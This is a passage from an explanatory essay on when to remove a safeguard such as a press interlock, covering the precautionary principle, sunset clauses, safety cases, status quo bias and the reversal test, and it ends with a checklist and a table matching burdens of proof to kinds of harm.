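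One argument for the principle is that people are bad at weighing this kind of choice. Farber describes evidence that people would rather gamble on a large, uncertain loss than pay to avoid it, and that they give too little weight to large losses even in the near future. A manager comparing £10,000 this year with a possible injury years from now is likely to make both mistakes. Placing a heavier burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the safeguard may partly correct for them.

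Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle can forbid every option, because there are often risks on both sides. In 1971, a supporter of routine smallpox vaccination could have demanded proof that no traveller would bring the disease into the United States, and an opponent could have demanded proof that the vaccine would not kill any more children. Neither could have supplied the proof the other demanded, and officials made a better decision by comparing the likely deaths with and without routine vaccination.

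The principle can also protect a claim that no evidence could refute. For example, a defender might argue that the interlock works as a deterrent, and count both a full log of demands and an empty one in its favour. The defender should be able to say what else we would see if the claim were true, such as a feeder that often jams. If no possible evidence would persuade the defender that the interlock is useless, the empty log isn't evidence for keeping it.

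### Sunset clauses

A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so the people who want the rule have to justify keeping it. This addresses the build-up of unexamined rules, which the precautionary principle and Chesterton's fence both make worse.

But a working safeguard prevents the injuries that its defenders could cite as evidence. Suppose that a factory group removes every interlock after five years unless its defenders can point to an injury or a genuine demand. If a press that needs its interlock averages 0.1 demands a year, it has a 61% chance of recording none in five years and losing the interlock. If nobody logs demands, the defenders need an injury that the interlock failed to prevent. The chance of losing the interlock then rises to 98%, so the group would remove nearly all its interlocks, whether or not they were needed.

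Renewal can also become a formality. For example, Congress kept renewing preclearance without updating the formula that the Supreme Court later struck down in *Shelby County*. A sunset clause works better if it also specifies what evidence someone must collect before the expiry date, and what happens if nobody collects it.

### A safety case for removal

The manager could instead write a safety case for the press without its interlock. The manager would have to explain why hands no longer enter the press, what else would stop the ram if one did, and whether a single fault could disable those other safeguards. The evidence might include thirty machine-years of logs with no demand on the interlock, a count of jams, and a test of the gate with its controller switched off. The manager would also have to explain how the factory would notice if the safety case was wrong.

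The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write it, and they usually want a particular answer. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25, which gave a probability without explaining it, is one example. Another is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They had relied on that record instead of doing the analysis that was supposed to test whether the aircraft was safe. An independent reviewer helps, especially one who tries to show that the case is wrong.

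The standard of proof in a safety case can also be impossible to meet. No one can test a flight computer long enough to show that it will fail less than once in a billion hours. If a factory demanded evidence like that before removing any safeguard, it would never remove one. The standard of proof should depend on the damage a mistake could do, as in the break-even calculation.

### Would anyone install it today?

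People tend to prefer whatever they already have, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. The economists Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable power and one with frequent cuts, to choose between more reliable power and cheaper power. About 60% of each group preferred the service they had, and about 6% wanted the other group's.

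In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this bias. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to reduce something whether it would be good to increase it. A person who rejects both changes should explain why the present amount is about right. A manager who refuses to remove one of three safeguards from a press should therefore be able to say why the factory doesn't add a fourth.

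A related question is whether the manager would install the interlock today if the press didn't have one. A manager who wouldn't, but still refuses to remove it, may just be used to having it. If the manager wants the interlock gone but would buy one for an identical new press, the annoyance of false stops may be the reason.

There can be good reasons to keep an old interlock but not buy a new one. Suppose a new interlock costs £80,000 to fit and lasts ten years, which adds £8,000 a year to the running cost. If an accident costs £300,000, the break-even belief is about 63% for buying an interlock and 34% for keeping an existing one. A manager with a 48.8% belief should therefore keep the old interlock but not buy a new one. Bostrom and Ord allow for such costs of changing from one state to another. Operators may also have learned to rely on an interlock, which is another reason to keep it,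 though a factory can retrain them.

### Questions to answer, in order

1. *What harm is the safeguard meant to prevent, and what else might it be preventing?* Set a time limit for finding out, and make it longer if the possible harm is severe.
2. *Can that harm still happen here?* Look for demands, near misses and the conditions that lead to them. If no one is recording these, start before deciding.
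3. *What else would stop the harm?* Assume that the safeguard has gone, then check whether one fault could defeat everything that remains.
4. *What would each mistake cost, and who would pay?* Include people who have no say in the decision.
5. *How sure do we need to be?* Work out the break-even belief, then see whether a reasonable change in the guesses would reverse the answer.
6. *How long could the harm stay hidden, and how quickly could we restore the safeguard?* If the harm would stay hidden for longer than it takes to become serious, find an earlier warning sign.
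7. *What result would change our minds?* Both sides should write this down before anyone removes or renews the safeguard.
8. *Would we install it today?* If the answer doesn't match the decision, find the reason.

An early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. For example, if the factory has scrapped the press, nobody needs to calculate a break-even belief for its interlock.

No single burden of proof suits every safeguard, but the kind of harm is a reasonable guide to which one to use.

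| If removing the safeguard is a mistake | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| The harm is small, appears quickly and is easy to reverse, as with an office spam filter | Use a short sunset clause, and remove the safeguard unless someone gives a good reason to keep it |
| The harm is serious but limited, and people can count demands, as with the press | Log demands and use the break-even calculation |
| The harm appears slowly, or the safeguard is slow to restore, as with childhood vaccination | Require a safety case, then remove it in stages while watching an early measure such as immunity |
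| The harm could be catastrophic or permanent, as with a reactor's emergency pumps | Use the precautionary principle, and require proof that the danger has gone or that an independent safeguard covers it |

If the safeguard can itself kill people or take away their rights, its defenders should also have to justify it regularly. Officials who keep such a safeguard are exposing people to a known harm, so they need evidence that it prevents a greater one.
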